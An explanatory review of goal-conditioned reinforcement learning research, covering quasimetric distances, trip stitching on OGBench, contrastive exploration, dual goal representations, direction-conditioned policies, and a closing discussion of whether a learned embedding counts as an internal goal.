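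A policy has horizon generalization if being optimal for every state-goal pair with d(s, g) < c makes it optimal for every pair at any distance. Myers and colleagues prove this for policies that follow a quasimetric, by repeatedly doubling the distance. Suppose the agent acts optimally for all goals within 10 steps, and its goal is 16 steps away. A shortest route to the goal passes through a waypoint 8 steps away, for which the agent already acts optimally. By planning invariance, it takes the same action for the goal, which is correct because the waypoint is on a shortest route. The same argument covers all goals within 20 steps, then 40, and so on.

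The triangle inequality alone isn't enough for reaching distant goals. If the true distance in the plus-shaped maze is capped at 10, it still obeys the triangle inequality and is correct for every goal up to 10 steps away. But a goal 40 steps away appears to be 10 steps away whichever way the agent moves, so the agent has no reason to prefer any direction. Waypoints don't help either, because a detour through any intermediate state looks longer than the direct trip. The theorem avoids this problem by defining the policy with the exact successor distance, but following that distance is optimal for distant goals anyway. When the distance is learned, training has to rule out the capped solution, as QRL does by pushing states apart.

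The agent must also learn to reach nearby goals everywhere. If it can't get through the crossing, it can't travel from west to east, however well it moves through the corridors. A random policy is perfectly invariant to planning because it ignores its goal, but it is bad at reaching nearby goals and worse at reaching distant ones. The theorem also doesn't cover states absent from training.

In practice, success falls with distance. Myers and colleagues write η for the fraction of success that survives each doubling, and define an agent's reach as its success rate added up over all distances, in units of the distance it has fully mastered. In the worst case,

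$$\text{Reach}=1+\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\quad\text{for }\eta<\tfrac12,$$

and it is infinite for larger η. With η = 0.1, the reach is only 1.125. An infinite reach doesn't imply reliable success at any particular distance, however. Five doublings leave a success rate of 3% if η is 0.5 and 33% if η is 0.8.

In a small navigation task, the researchers collected short trips and estimated the distance between states by the average number of steps. They then repeatedly replaced each distance with the shortest sum through a third state, as in Dijkstra's algorithm. An agent that followed the corrected distances reached distant goals almost as well as nearby ones, and did much better than an agent that followed the raw averages.

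With neural networks, η was about 0.5 for contrastive critics that use a straight-line distance and about 0.8 for contrastive metric distillation, which uses a quasimetric network. A critic that processes all its inputs in one network did worse than either. The methods that gained least from added waypoints tended to generalize furthest, although the comparison covered only five trained agents.

The quasimetric also helped in harder simulations. Myers and colleagues trained a four-legged ant and a humanoid on goals within 10 metres, then tested them on goals up to 50 metres away. At longer distances, the quasimetric kept more of its success than the standard contrastive critic in both a winding ant maze and the humanoid task. No method came close to perfect generalization in the ant experiments.

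### Joining recorded trips

The standard test for joining trips is *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024). *OGBench* points out that joining is useful even if every recording is optimal. For example, perfect recordings of a robot moving one cube at a time don't show it moving two in a row, but an agent could combine them to move two.

Most of the benchmark's mazes come with two types of dataset. In one, the recorded agent repeatedly heads for random places throughout the maze. In the other, each trip covers at most four cells, and the learner has to join up to eight trips to reach its goal. According to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), goals in the giant maze can be 30 cells away. The table compares success rates, in percent, for long and short recorded trips.

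| Maze | Contrastive | QRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large | 39 → 0 | 86 → 84 | 58 → 13 |
| Point, giant | 27 → 0 | 68 → 50 | 46 → 0 |
| Ant, medium | 95 → 53 | 88 → 59 | 96 → 94 |
| Ant, large | 83 → 11 | 75 → 18 | 91 → 67 |
| Ant, giant | 16 → 0 | 14 → 0 | 65 → 2 |
| Humanoid, medium | 60 → 36 | 21 → 18 | 89 → 88 |

QRL's success fell only a little in the large point maze, as the triangle inequality would suggest, but it fell by more than half in the large ant maze. This may be because two points can pass through exactly the same position, whereas two ants almost never share the same position, joint angles and speeds. The ants' trips therefore rarely have a state in common, so a critic has to recognise when two different states are close enough to switch from one trip to the other.

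A contrastive critic that fits its data exactly shouldn't be able to join separate recorded trajectories to reach a new goal. If a goal never followed a state-action pair in the recordings, its occupancy for that pair is zero, so its ideal score is minus infinity. The 53% result in the medium ant maze must therefore come from the encoders generalizing beyond the recorded pairs. The same method scored zero in the point mazes.

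HIQL was usually the best of these methods for the ant and the humanoid, which suggests that intermediate goals help even without a quasimetric. *MSPR* (2026) compared methods on five datasets of short trips, and HIQL was again the strongest. In the medium ant maze, HIQL succeeded 93% of the time. The paper's own method, which learns representations by prediction at several time scales and has no high-level policy, reached 78%, and the better of two versions of dual goal representations reached 56%. The multistep quasimetric method of Zheng and colleagues can now sometimes solve the giant ant maze, with a 35% success rate using short trips.

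Better training data can also help. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) trains a model to generate goals beyond the end of a recorded trip, then adds them to an imitation policy's training data. This improved the policy's ability to combine parts of different trips on various OGBench tasks. Without the generated goals, the policy did moderately well in small mazes but poorly in larger ones.

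### Temporal representation alignment

An imitation policy can also gain some of this ability from how it encodes goals. In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy to copy demonstrations while a contrastive loss aligned the embedding of each state with those of later states. Another aligned written instructions with images of the finished task. The policy received the embedding of the goal image or the instruction, and used no planning or value function.

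Suppose one demonstration leads from s to w and another from w to g. An ordinary imitation policy has not been trained to start at s with g as its goal. Temporal alignment draws the goal embeddings of w and g towards the state embedding of w, and so towards each other. When the policy receives g's embedding at s, it may therefore act as it would for w, which it was trained to reach from s.

The paper also bounds the policy's error on tasks up to α times as long as the demonstrations. The error grows by at most

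$$\frac{\alpha-1}{2\alpha}\quad\text{for }1<\alpha\le2,$$

with an additional (α − 2)/(2α) for longer tasks. The error is a mean squared difference in actions, scaled so that it can't exceed 1. The bound allows an increase of 0.25 at twice the length and 0.625 at four times. It also assumes that the policy already acts for a distant goal by averaging its actions over likely waypoints, which is much of what needs explaining.

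The evidence from a real robot arm is stronger. The researchers trained the robot on over 50,000 demonstrations of individual tasks, then gave it instructions that combined several tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Type of instruction | With alignment | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Several similar tasks in a row | 88.9 | 30 |
| Several objects described by type, such as "food items" | 83.3 | 43.3 |
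| Steps that depend on earlier ones | 60 | 33.3 |

The lead was smaller with goal images than with instructions, at 60% against 46.7% on tasks with several objects and 43.3% against 20% on tasks with dependent steps. The differences on single-step tasks weren't statistically significant.

The most informative comparison is with GRIF, which in these experiments is the same method without temporal alignment. Given written instructions, GRIF never completed six of the 13 tasks, while the aligned policy completed each of those six at least half the time. Adding a reinforcement learning objective to the aligned policy made no significant difference.

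Temporal alignment helps less as tasks get longer. Zheng and colleagues tested it with goal images, and it moved one object to its place in 9 of 15 trials, two objects in 6, three in 1 and four in none. On the OGBench datasets with short trips, Myers and colleagues found that alignment raised success over plain imitation from 46% to 61% in the medium ant maze and from 29% to 46% in the medium humanoid maze. It did worse than plain imitation when the ant had to dribble a ball, succeeding 17% of the time against 25%. They report that the benefit also shrinks on tasks that plain imitation can't solve at all.

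### One distant goal and no reward

In all of these experiments, the agent had practised or recorded something close to the parts of its task. In an extreme test, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024, *A Single Goal is All You Need*) gave a contrastive agent one observation of a difficult goal state, such as a block already in the correct bin, and told it to pursue that goal in every attempt. It received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the critic has no data on how to get there, and the researchers expected the method to explore badly.

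Three of the tasks were for a robot: picking up a block and putting it in a bin, putting a lid on a box, and inserting a peg into a hole. The fourth was getting through a spiral maze. An agent that moved at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each robot task or 400,000 attempts at the maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 9,329 attempts with the block, 3,197 with the lid, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze.

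Long before its first success, the robot arm learned skills in a sensible order, first moving its hand around, then nudging and sliding the object, and then picking it up. The solutions differed between training runs. In one, the arm pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across. In another, it lifted the block and dropped it gently. Exploration slowed once the agent could reach the goal reliably.

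The agent did better than both the same algorithm with a range of practice goals that people had chosen and a standard actor-critic agent with a detailed reward for progress. Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. Exploration became ineffective when they replaced the inner product with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together. The agent did worse when they trained the actor only on the difficult goal, so it needs to learn from other goals even though it only pursues one. The researchers concluded that the embeddings drive exploration but said they didn't know how.

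### Why the agent seeks unfamiliar states

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation, with one part for the actor and one for the critic. In their version, every embedding has length 1.

The actor maximises φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g). Assume that contrastive training makes φ(s, a) the average of ψ over the states that later follow. Then

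$$\varphi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_f)^\top\psi(g)\big],$$

where s_f is a future state from the usual discounted distribution. The actor therefore behaves as if every state paid a reward equal to the similarity between its embedding and the goal's. This can only be approximate, because an average of different unit vectors is shorter than 1.

The critic changes these rewards as the agent explores. At the start of training, all embeddings are nearly the same, including the goal's. Contrastive training has to spread out the embeddings of visited states to tell them apart, but their shared component along the goal's embedding limits how far they can spread. If two unit vectors both have a component of 0.9 along the goal's embedding, their inner product can't fall below 0.62, whereas it can fall to −1 if that component is zero. Training therefore turns the embeddings of visited states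 away from the goal's, which makes unvisited states more attractive by comparison. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states on the way there. This raises their similarity to the goal, so the agent can follow them to reach it again.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that visited states become orthogonal to the goal in a simplified setting where the goal's embedding stays fixed and all others start with the same component along it. They also tested the explanation in several experiments:

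- In a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a separate 16-dimensional vector for each state and no neural network, frequently visited states became less similar to the goal before the first success and more similar afterwards. Replacing the vectors with a table of similarities, trained by the same rule, required roughly 100 times as much experience.
- In a maze with four rooms, the researchers gave a small patch the goal's embedding. The agent was drawn to the patch, and often made a detour through it even on trips where it reached the real goal.
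- When they gave one room the opposite of the goal's embedding, the agent avoided that room and found other routes, both during training and afterwards.
- When they moved the agent close to the goal partway through training, it went to the nearest area with high similarity, even if a shorter path led directly to the goal.

In one test, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the goal's embedding with a random vector that didn't correspond to any place in the maze. The agent still explored the whole maze, room by room. Once every state had become orthogonal to the random vector, it wandered without direction. The agent therefore doesn't need any knowledge of the goal to seek out unfamiliar states, only a fixed target vector that states resemble at first and resemble less after it visits them.

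The target still has to stay the same across attempts. When the researchers drew a new random target for every attempt, the similarities of visited states didn't fall to zero, and the agent often got stuck in small areas. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses no target and instead rewards an agent for visiting states whose embeddings are poor predictors of what follows.

Information about the goal may still guide exploration when a neural network computes the embeddings, because from the beginning of training the network can treat states that resemble the goal differently from other states. Bastankhah and colleagues added a dimension to the four-room maze that the agent could move along but that was irrelevant to reaching the goal. Their agent visited 40% of the enlarged space, while an agent with a standard novelty bonus visited 65%. The difference could reflect information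 about the goal, but the network might also just have ruled out places near those the agent had already visited.

Guidance from the goal's features can also mislead. When Liu and colleagues gave their neural-network agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored. The agent with the imaginary goal, which had a separate vector for each state, covered all of them. The two experiments differ in other ways, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

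### Goals outside the data and goals that aren't states

An encoder produces a vector for any input of the right size, even if the vector is meaningless. If a goal is unlike anything in training, no example has constrained where its vector lies. The triangle inequality makes the resulting distances consistent with one another, but it doesn't ensure that they are correct. Training in both the fourth-room test of Schaul and colleagues and the five-room test of Daval and colleagues included states from the new rooms, so neither test shows that an encoder can handle a type of place it has never seen.

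Many goals can be satisfied by more than one state. By default, the goal input in OGBench is a complete state, including the posture of the ant or humanoid, even though success in the mazes depends only on position. The encoder has to learn which details to ignore. For this reason, OGBench also provides a version in which the goal input contains only the relevant information.

A goal that is a set of acceptable states causes a further problem for the geometry. Suppose the goal on the one-way loop is "B or D". The set is one step from A, because B is next. The shortest distance from the set to D is zero, because D is in the set. Adding the two gives a distance of one step from A to D, but the actual distance is three. The shortest distance to a set works for a final goal, but it can't be added to a distance from the set as if the set were a single waypoint.

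Bastankhah and colleagues gave an agent two goals by adding their embeddings and rescaling the sum to length 1. In the four-room maze, the agent visited both goals about equally often, and in many attempts it alternated between them. The test was small, with both goals in the same room, and an average of embeddings can be far from every state it is meant to represent. Some goals, such as keeping a door closed all day, have no final state. A reward can describe such a goal, and a forward-backward representation can turn the reward into a vector, but the agent has no destination to measure a distance to.

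## Whether the acting policy uses the geometry

In standard contrastive reinforcement learning, the actor takes the raw goal as input and doesn't need the critic or its geometry after training. The overview diagram in Eysenbach and colleagues' paper shows a simpler agent that picks the action whose embedding φ(s, a) is closest to ψ(g). Training pushes the actor towards the same choices, but the trained actor doesn't compute φ or ψ. Korniak and colleagues still described the standard method this way in 2026.

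Other agents keep part of the geometry after training:

| Role of the geometry | Example | What the finished agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| It trains the actor | Standard contrastive reinforcement learning | Only the actor |
| It supplies the actor's input | Dual goal representations | The actor and the goal encoder |
| The agent consults it before each action | The Rubik's Cube solver that moves to the position nearest the goal | The encoder and a model of each move |

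An agent can combine these roles. C-Slerp, for example, uses the geometry to choose a waypoint, then gives the waypoint's embedding to the actor.

### What the critic passes on to the actor

During training, the critic influences the actor only through a gradient. If the actor has weights η and outputs the action a = μ(s, g), the gradient of the critic's score is

$$\nabla_\eta\,\varphi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)=\left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top}\psi(g).$$

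The last two factors multiply to give one number per action dimension, which pushes that part of the actor's action up or down. For a robot arm with seven motors, each example gives the actor seven numbers, even if the embeddings have 64 dimensions. The actor learns which actions score well under the geometry, but this training doesn't require it to copy the geometry.

On the one-way loop, the best policy is to stay if the agent is at its goal and move on otherwise. An agent at A should therefore move on whether its goal is B, C or D. The critic gives these goals different scores, but an actor can follow the best policy without distinguishing them.

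*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar gap in agents that play video games. It compared agents whose actor and critic share the layers that process the screen with agents whose actor and critic have separate layers. Separating the layers lowered a measure of how well the internal features distinguish consecutive moments from unrelated ones by 96% for the actor and raised it by 324% for the critic. Information about which action the agent had taken between two moments rose by 23% in the actor and fell by 48% in the critic. Information about value rose by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic, so the actor didn't lose everything a critic needs. These agents had no goal input and learned only from their current policy's experience, so the percentages may not carry over to contrastive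 agents.

There is direct evidence that the critic encodes distances. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent on images of a nine-room maze, then used linear regression to predict the length of the shortest path to the goal from the critic's features, φ(s, a). The predictions were more accurate than those from an actor-critic agent with relabelling or from an untrained image network. Because the test used only the critic's features, we can't tell from it whether the actor had also learned the distances.

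### Dual goal representations

The simplest way to give the actor the geometry is to describe the goal with it, as a dual goal representation does by listing the temporal distances to the goal from every state. Park and colleagues prove that this list is sufficient by constructing a policy that uses it:

1. For each action, consider the states s′ to which it could lead.
2. Look up the distance from each s′ to the goal in the list, and convert it into a value, γ^d(s′, g).
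3. Take the action with the highest average value.

Since γ^d(s′, g) equals the optimal value of s′, this policy always takes an optimal action.

This policy requires knowledge of where each action leads and which entry in the list belongs to which state. The theorem shows that the list contains enough information, but not that a neural network will learn the lookup. A raw goal state and an arbitrary serial number for each state also contain enough information, so sufficiency alone is no reason to prefer distances.

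A second theorem gives a better reason. If two camera images show the same underlying situation under different lighting, the distance to each from any state is the same, so they have identical dual representations. The theorem assumes that every image corresponds to exactly one underlying state. When Park and colleagues added random noise to the test goals in three environments, agents with learned dual representations coped better than agents with raw goals.

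Another experiment used exact distances in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button toggles that button and its neighbours. Describing each board by its distances from 64 random boards greatly improved learning speed and success, even though the ordinary description identifies every board equally well. The agent received this description of both its current board and its target, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

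With continuous states, the list would be infinitely long, so in practice a separate learner receives the goal embedding ψ(g) from a factorized value function. The table shows success rates in percent when that learner is GCIVL, the bootstrapped method.

| Dataset | Raw goal | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 16 | 28 |
| Ant, dribbling a ball | 47 | 31 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 35 | 60 |
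| Robot arm, several objects | 46 | 72 |
| Average of 13 datasets without images | 34 | 41 |
| Ant, large maze, camera images | 26 | 40 |
| Robot arm, larger button puzzle, camera images | 65 | 0 |

The average rose from 33% to 39% with contrastive learning and from 20% to 23% with an imitation method. The inner product also worked better than the straight-line distance between embeddings from a single encoder, averaging 42% compared with 38%.

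The failure on the image puzzle probably comes from encoding the goal separately. The raw-goal agent stacks the current image and the goal image before processing them, which makes it easy to compare buttons. When Park and colleagues made it process the images separately, its success rate also fell to zero.

They also tried using the factorized value to train the policy directly, without a second value function. Success rose from 28% to 58% in the large ant maze but fell on the other five tasks compared, including from 71% to 50% on one with several objects. They suggest that the inner product is too restrictive for choosing actions. In a maze, a good description of the goal may need only a position, but moving an ant also requires information about its joints. A geometry can therefore be useful as an input to the policy but a poor signal for training it, or the reverse.

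### Exact distances, corrupted distances and random codes

If distances make a dual representation useful, more accurate distances should make it more useful. Sakib and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes where they could calculate the shortest paths. They chose landmarks from the recorded data, 256 for the ant and humanoid agents and 64 for the point agent, and represented each goal by its exact distances from the landmarks. They then trained new agents with these goal representations, keeping the data, learning algorithm and networks the same.

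Six of nine comparisons between exact and learned codes showed no statistically clear difference. The exact code did better in the medium humanoid maze with GCIVL (34.2% against 27.8%) and in the medium point maze with contrastive learning (57.4% against 37.8%). The learned code did better in the medium point maze with GCIVL (70.9% against 62.7%).

The learned code might already have been accurate enough, so the researchers also made the exact one worse. They added fixed random errors either to all the distances or only to the furthest quarter. To measure how much distance information survived, they estimated the length of the best route through any landmark a_i,

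$$\hat d(s,g)=\min_i\,\big[d(a_i,s)+c_i(g)\big],$$

where c_i(g) is the i-th number in the goal's code, and compared the order of these estimates with the order of the true distances. The strongest errors in the furthest quarter changed the rank correlation for distant goals from 1.00 to −0.41, so the code ranked them roughly backwards. In the large ant maze, this reduced success by only 6.4 percentage points with GCIVL and 5.1 with contrastive learning, and neither drop was statistically clear. Effects of this size are still possible, because the confidence intervals were wide.

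A trained probe would not have detected the damage. In this maze, a small network could predict distances almost perfectly from the learned code, a random projection of the goal, or the raw coordinates, because any code that identifies the goal's location lets such a network compute the distances. Decoding distances from a representation is therefore weak evidence that the representation has a useful geometry.

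The most extreme test replaced each maze cell's code with random numbers, which identify the cell but contain no information about distance. The table shows GCIVL's success rates in the large ant maze. The second column gives results for the same kinds of code added to the agent's description of its current state.

| Code | As the goal input | Added to the state input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | 30.0 | 64.7 |
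| Random numbers | 31.9 | 71.5 |
| Learned dual representation | 32.2 | not tested |

The random code worked as well as the others when it described the goal, and worked far better when it described the agent's position. Success was 15.7% with the raw goal and roughly double that with a random code. This may be because the codes depend only on the maze cell, whereas a raw goal also includes the ant's joint angles, which are irrelevant to success.

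Adding a state code with exact distances also raised contrastive learning's success rate from 80.8% to 89.9%. Corrupting the distances in the state code improved GCIVL by up to another 19.8 points. The agents therefore seem to need a clearer signal of where they are more than they need the distances themselves.

The researchers turned this into a practical method that doesn't require a map by adding sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates to its state input. With the learned goal code, GCIVL's success in the large ant maze rose from 32.2% to 83.9%. With the raw goal, it rose to 71.0%, so the learned code still added 12.9 points. A larger actor didn't produce the same improvement, and rescaling the coordinates reduced success to 7.1%. The researchers don't know exactly why the extra features work.

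Two results complicate the conclusion that distances in the goal input are unimportant:

- In the large point maze with contrastive learning, success was 43% with exact distances and between 15% and 32% with corrupted ones. But the exact result varied widely between runs, and each corrupted version had only two runs.
- The researchers also let the state determine which entries of the goal code to attend to, in both the actor and the value network. This raised success with exact distances from 30.0% to 63.2%, but had little effect with the learned code. The ordinary design, which joins the state and the goal into one input, may therefore be bad at using accurate distances.

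In the second result, the network's attention mostly went to landmarks near the goal, whether or not they were on the best route, so the result doesn't mean that the network had learned to find shortest paths. Part of the improvement may again come from a better encoding of the agent's position, since attention helped much less when the agent already had a code for its state.

All of these experiments used navigation with positions and joint angles as input, and the changes that helped the ant didn't help in the point mazes. Attention also didn't help on the two robot-arm tasks in the study. The experiments therefore don't rule out a benefit from better goal codes for robot arms, where Park and colleagues saw some of their largest gains.

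The critic could also learn its own geometry in these experiments. In the contrastive version, the critic's score is u(s, a)ᵀv(c(g)), where c(g) is the supplied code and v is another learned encoder. Even if the code is meaningless, v can learn from the recorded trips which goals are close together, and the critic can use this to train the actor. The results are about how to describe a goal to the agent and don't show that the critic's own embeddings are unimportant.

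### Giving the actor a direction

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the actor a direction from the critic's embedding space. Their argument starts from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the lowest cost d* of reaching a goal:

$$\min_a\big[c(s,a)+\nabla_s d^*(s,g)^\top f(s,a)\big]=0.$$

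Here c is the cost of an action per unit of time, and f is the velocity that it produces. The goal appears only in the gradient, the slope of the distance at the agent's current state, so the best action depends on the goal only through this slope. Suppose the velocity is f₀(s) + G(s)a and the cost is c₀(s) + ½aᵀR(s)a. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero then gives

$$a^*=-R(s)^{-1}G(s)^\top\nabla_s d^*(s,g).$$

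A dual representation gives the distance to the goal from every state, but this agent needs only the gradient of that distance at its current state. The result assumes deterministic motion and a smooth distance function.

In practice, the agent approximates the slope with the critic's goal encoder:

$$v=\psi(g)-\psi(s),\qquad r=\lVert v\rVert,\qquad \text{direction}=v/r.$$

The encoder uses only the part of the state that defines success, such as the position of an object that the robot has to push. The actor receives the direction, the distance r and the full state. It still has to learn which actions move the embedding in that direction. The distance is the same both ways, so it can't represent one-way travel times. (The workshop paper describes the geometry as asymmetric, but the later and fuller *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* points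 out that this distance is symmetric.)

Every 25 steps during training, the agent samples 32 states it has already visited and picks as its next waypoint the one whose embedding has the largest inner product with the goal's embedding. After training, it heads directly for the final goal and needs only the actor and the goal encoder. The table compares success rates in percent for seven of the nine tasks, with and without waypoints during training.

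| Task | Raw goal | Direction, with waypoints | Direction, without waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, big maze | 18.3 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Ant, U-shaped maze | 40.8 | 55.0 | 46.2 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Ant, movable obstacle | 45.6 | 42.7 | 19.5 |
| Ant, moving a ball | 22.6 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 4.4 | 55.4 | 74.2 |
| Robot arm, hard pushing | 28.8 | 47.7 | 69.0 |

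The version with waypoints had higher average success than the raw-goal agent on seven of the nine tasks, although many of the maze differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The pushing results are the strongest evidence that the actor's input matters. A raw-goal actor with as many parameters as the direction-conditioned one reached only 4.7% success on the easy pushing task.

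Waypoints helped when the agent rarely reached its final goal early in training, but they lowered success on several other tasks. The workshop paper attributed the poor result with the ball to errors in the learned slope. The later experiments suggest that the waypoints were the cause instead, because the direction-conditioned agent nearly matched the raw-goal agent without waypoints.

The geometry was also not very useful for picking waypoints. In a U-shaped maze test, at least one of the 32 candidates was on a shortest route 77.7% of the time, but the agent's rule picked such a candidate only 13% to 19% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random choice. Choosing the candidate with the shortest total learned distance from the agent through the waypoint to the goal raised the agent's rate to 29% to 33%, but the researchers didn't train agents with that rule.

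### Better distances and reversed directions

In a simple U-shaped maze where shortest paths could be calculated, distances between the direction-conditioned agent's embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.756 with true path length, compared with 0.471 for the raw-goal agent. Each encoder had learned from its own agent's experience, so the higher correlation may partly reflect different data. Yet the agents' average success over training was almost identical, at 84.7% and 84.6%, and in an open room the raw-goal agent did better.

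To test whether the actor relied on the direction, the researchers changed it after training. They used a simulated wheeled robot that can drive forwards and turn but can't move sideways. The robot reached 45.8% of its goals with the correct direction, but 0.2% when only the direction was reversed. Setting the direction to zero or using another goal's direction also greatly reduced success.

A similar test used a puck-pushing task, in which the robot must get behind the puck before moving it. The direction-conditioned agent succeeded in 35.9% of trials and the raw-goal agent in 27.9%. They made contact from a useful side in 55.1% and 43.7% of trials, respectively. With the direction reversed, the direction-conditioned agent still often touched the puck but succeeded in only 2.9% of trials, so the actor evidently used the direction to decide where to push.

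Another experiment replaced the final goal with the midpoint of a shortest path. If the actor is invariant to planning, it should take about the same action for both. The researchers compared actions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.789 for midpoints on the path and −0.072 for equally distant targets off the path. The agent moved broadly in a correct direction 95.2% of the time when given the midpoint, compared with 41.9% when given the off-path target. Any good raw-goal policy would also take similar actions for a goal and a point on the way to it, and the experiment didn't include a raw-goal agent, so we can't tell whether the direction input was responsible.

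An actor can also use the geometry of a standard contrastive critic that it didn't help to train. The researchers froze both encoders of a trained raw-goal agent in the big ant maze and trained a new direction-conditioned actor on them. The new actor reached 23.0% of its goals, close to the 25.4% of an agent that learned its encoders and actor together, though the new actor's result took more total experience. This was a single training run, but it suggests that the critic had learned something useful that the original actor never received as input.

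### Why a random label can be enough

The reversal test changed the input of an agent that had already finished learning, whereas in the random-code test Sakib and colleagues trained a new agent with every code. This may explain why changing the geometry made the agent fail almost completely in the reversal test, while removing it from the goal input made no clear difference in the random-code test.

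Suppose an agent on the loop learns with arbitrary goal labels, such as 17 for C and 4 for D. It can learn to stop at the state whose label it receives. If someone swaps the labels after training, the agent will go to the wrong state every time. This shows that it uses the labels, even though they contain no information about distance. An agent trained with the swapped labels would learn just as well. Similarly, an actor trained with reversed directions could learn to interpret them correctly, since reversing a direction doesn't remove any information.

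The reversal test shows that the actor depends on its goal input, but not that the input's geometry must be accurate. The random-code test shows that an actor can learn to act without distance information in its goal input. Neither test removes the critic's geometry from training.

A direction also changes as the agent moves, because it depends on both the goal and the agent's current position, while a dual representation or a random code depends only on the goal. Direction-conditioned policies therefore change the state side of the input too, which is where Sakib and colleagues found the largest improvements. Some of the gain in pushing tasks could come from the policy receiving an encoded object position rather than from the accuracy of the learned distances.

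A random label should be less useful for a goal that the agent never saw in training. Sakib and colleagues' recorded trips cover the mazes widely, so the agents could learn what most labels meant. If a cell was never a goal in training, its random code would give the actor no information about its location. A code based on distances would resemble the codes of neighbouring cells, and the actor might be able to generalise from those. The experiments didn't hold out parts of the mazes to test this.

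A direct test, which neither study reports, would be to train a direction-conditioned actor with a fixed random encoder in place of ψ. The input would still change with the agent's position and identify the goal, but it would contain nothing learned about travel times. If this agent did as well as the original, the input format would explain the improvement. If it did worse, that would be much stronger evidence that the actor benefits from the learned geometry.

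## Whether the geometry is an internal goal

If reversing a robot's direction input makes it drive the wrong way, the robot is clearly using that input. Whether the input is also an internal goal depends on what other requirements a goal must meet, and researchers in AI, animal behaviour and the philosophy of mind set different ones.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that AI systems could come to pursue goals nobody intended. It defines an agent as planning towards internally-represented goals if the agent consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with learned models of the current situation, the effects of actions, and reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where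 each would lead, and uses the predicted rewards to improve its plan. If the reward model has learned to recognise desirable outcomes robustly, those outcomes count as goals.

A factorized agent packs these ingredients more tightly. The score φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) combines a prediction of where an action leads with a specification of where the agent should end up. The argument that ψ(g) represents the agent's goal needs four premises:

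1. ψ(g) carries information about an outcome.
2. That information steers the agent's behaviour.
3. It does so through predictions of what the agent's actions lead to.
4. The outcome is one that the agent favours.

### Information, error and use

An encoder that gives different goals different vectors meets premise 1 almost automatically. But a list of serial numbers would meet it too, so information alone is a weak standard. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science for when a pattern of activity in a neural network represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

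Error is the hardest of these to define. Suppose a faulty encoder maps C to the vector it normally gives D, so an agent on the one-way loop stops at D when its goal was C. Correlation alone doesn't justify calling the vector wrong, because the fault only shows that the correlation holds less often than we thought. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that the error must be an error by the system's own standards, not an outside interpreter's.

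One answer, which Harding illustrates with a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is that learning can set the standard for what counts as an error. Training preserved the network's weights because they tended to bring the agent to the state given as its goal. By that standard, a vector that sends the agent to D instead is an error.

This standard becomes ambiguous when the parts of an agent learn different tasks. At the junction in the earlier example, a contrastive critic scores the slow corridor above the quick route. The critic is correct as a classifier, because it accurately describes what followed in the recordings, but it is a misleading guide to the goal. Whether it misrepresents anything depends on whether we judge it by its own training task or by the whole agent's task.

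Most of the geometry is also descriptive, unlike a goal. A learned distance of two steps is false if the trip takes three, whereas the goal of being at C is just not yet achieved when the agent is somewhere else.

We can test premise 2 by changing the information inside the network, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Direction-conditioned agents pass this test. In a standard contrastive agent, there is nothing to change, because the finished actor doesn't use ψ(g). The geometry did shape the actor's weights during training, but that doesn't make it the actor's internal goal. For these agents, premise 2 is plausible only for the actor's own encoding of the goal, which could be quite different from ψ(g).

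### Prediction or habit

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. A rat that runs through a maze to water might be heading for the water or just have a habit of turning left at the second corner. Dickinson and Balleine developed tests to separate the two. *Corticostriatal Intrusions* describes them as measuring sensitivity to the value of an outcome and to the relationship between an action and its outcome. A devaluation test makes the outcome worthless, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill beforehand. A contingency degradation test also delivers the outcome when the animal does nothing, so acting makes less difference.

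In an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), the water is moved, and if the rat soon stops running to the old location, that is evidence that it had a goal. Habits also change, but according to *Concepts in Decision Making* (Shea, 2008), they do so only after considerable experience of failing to get the reward, whereas immediate and high sensitivity to devaluation is the signature of goal-directed control.

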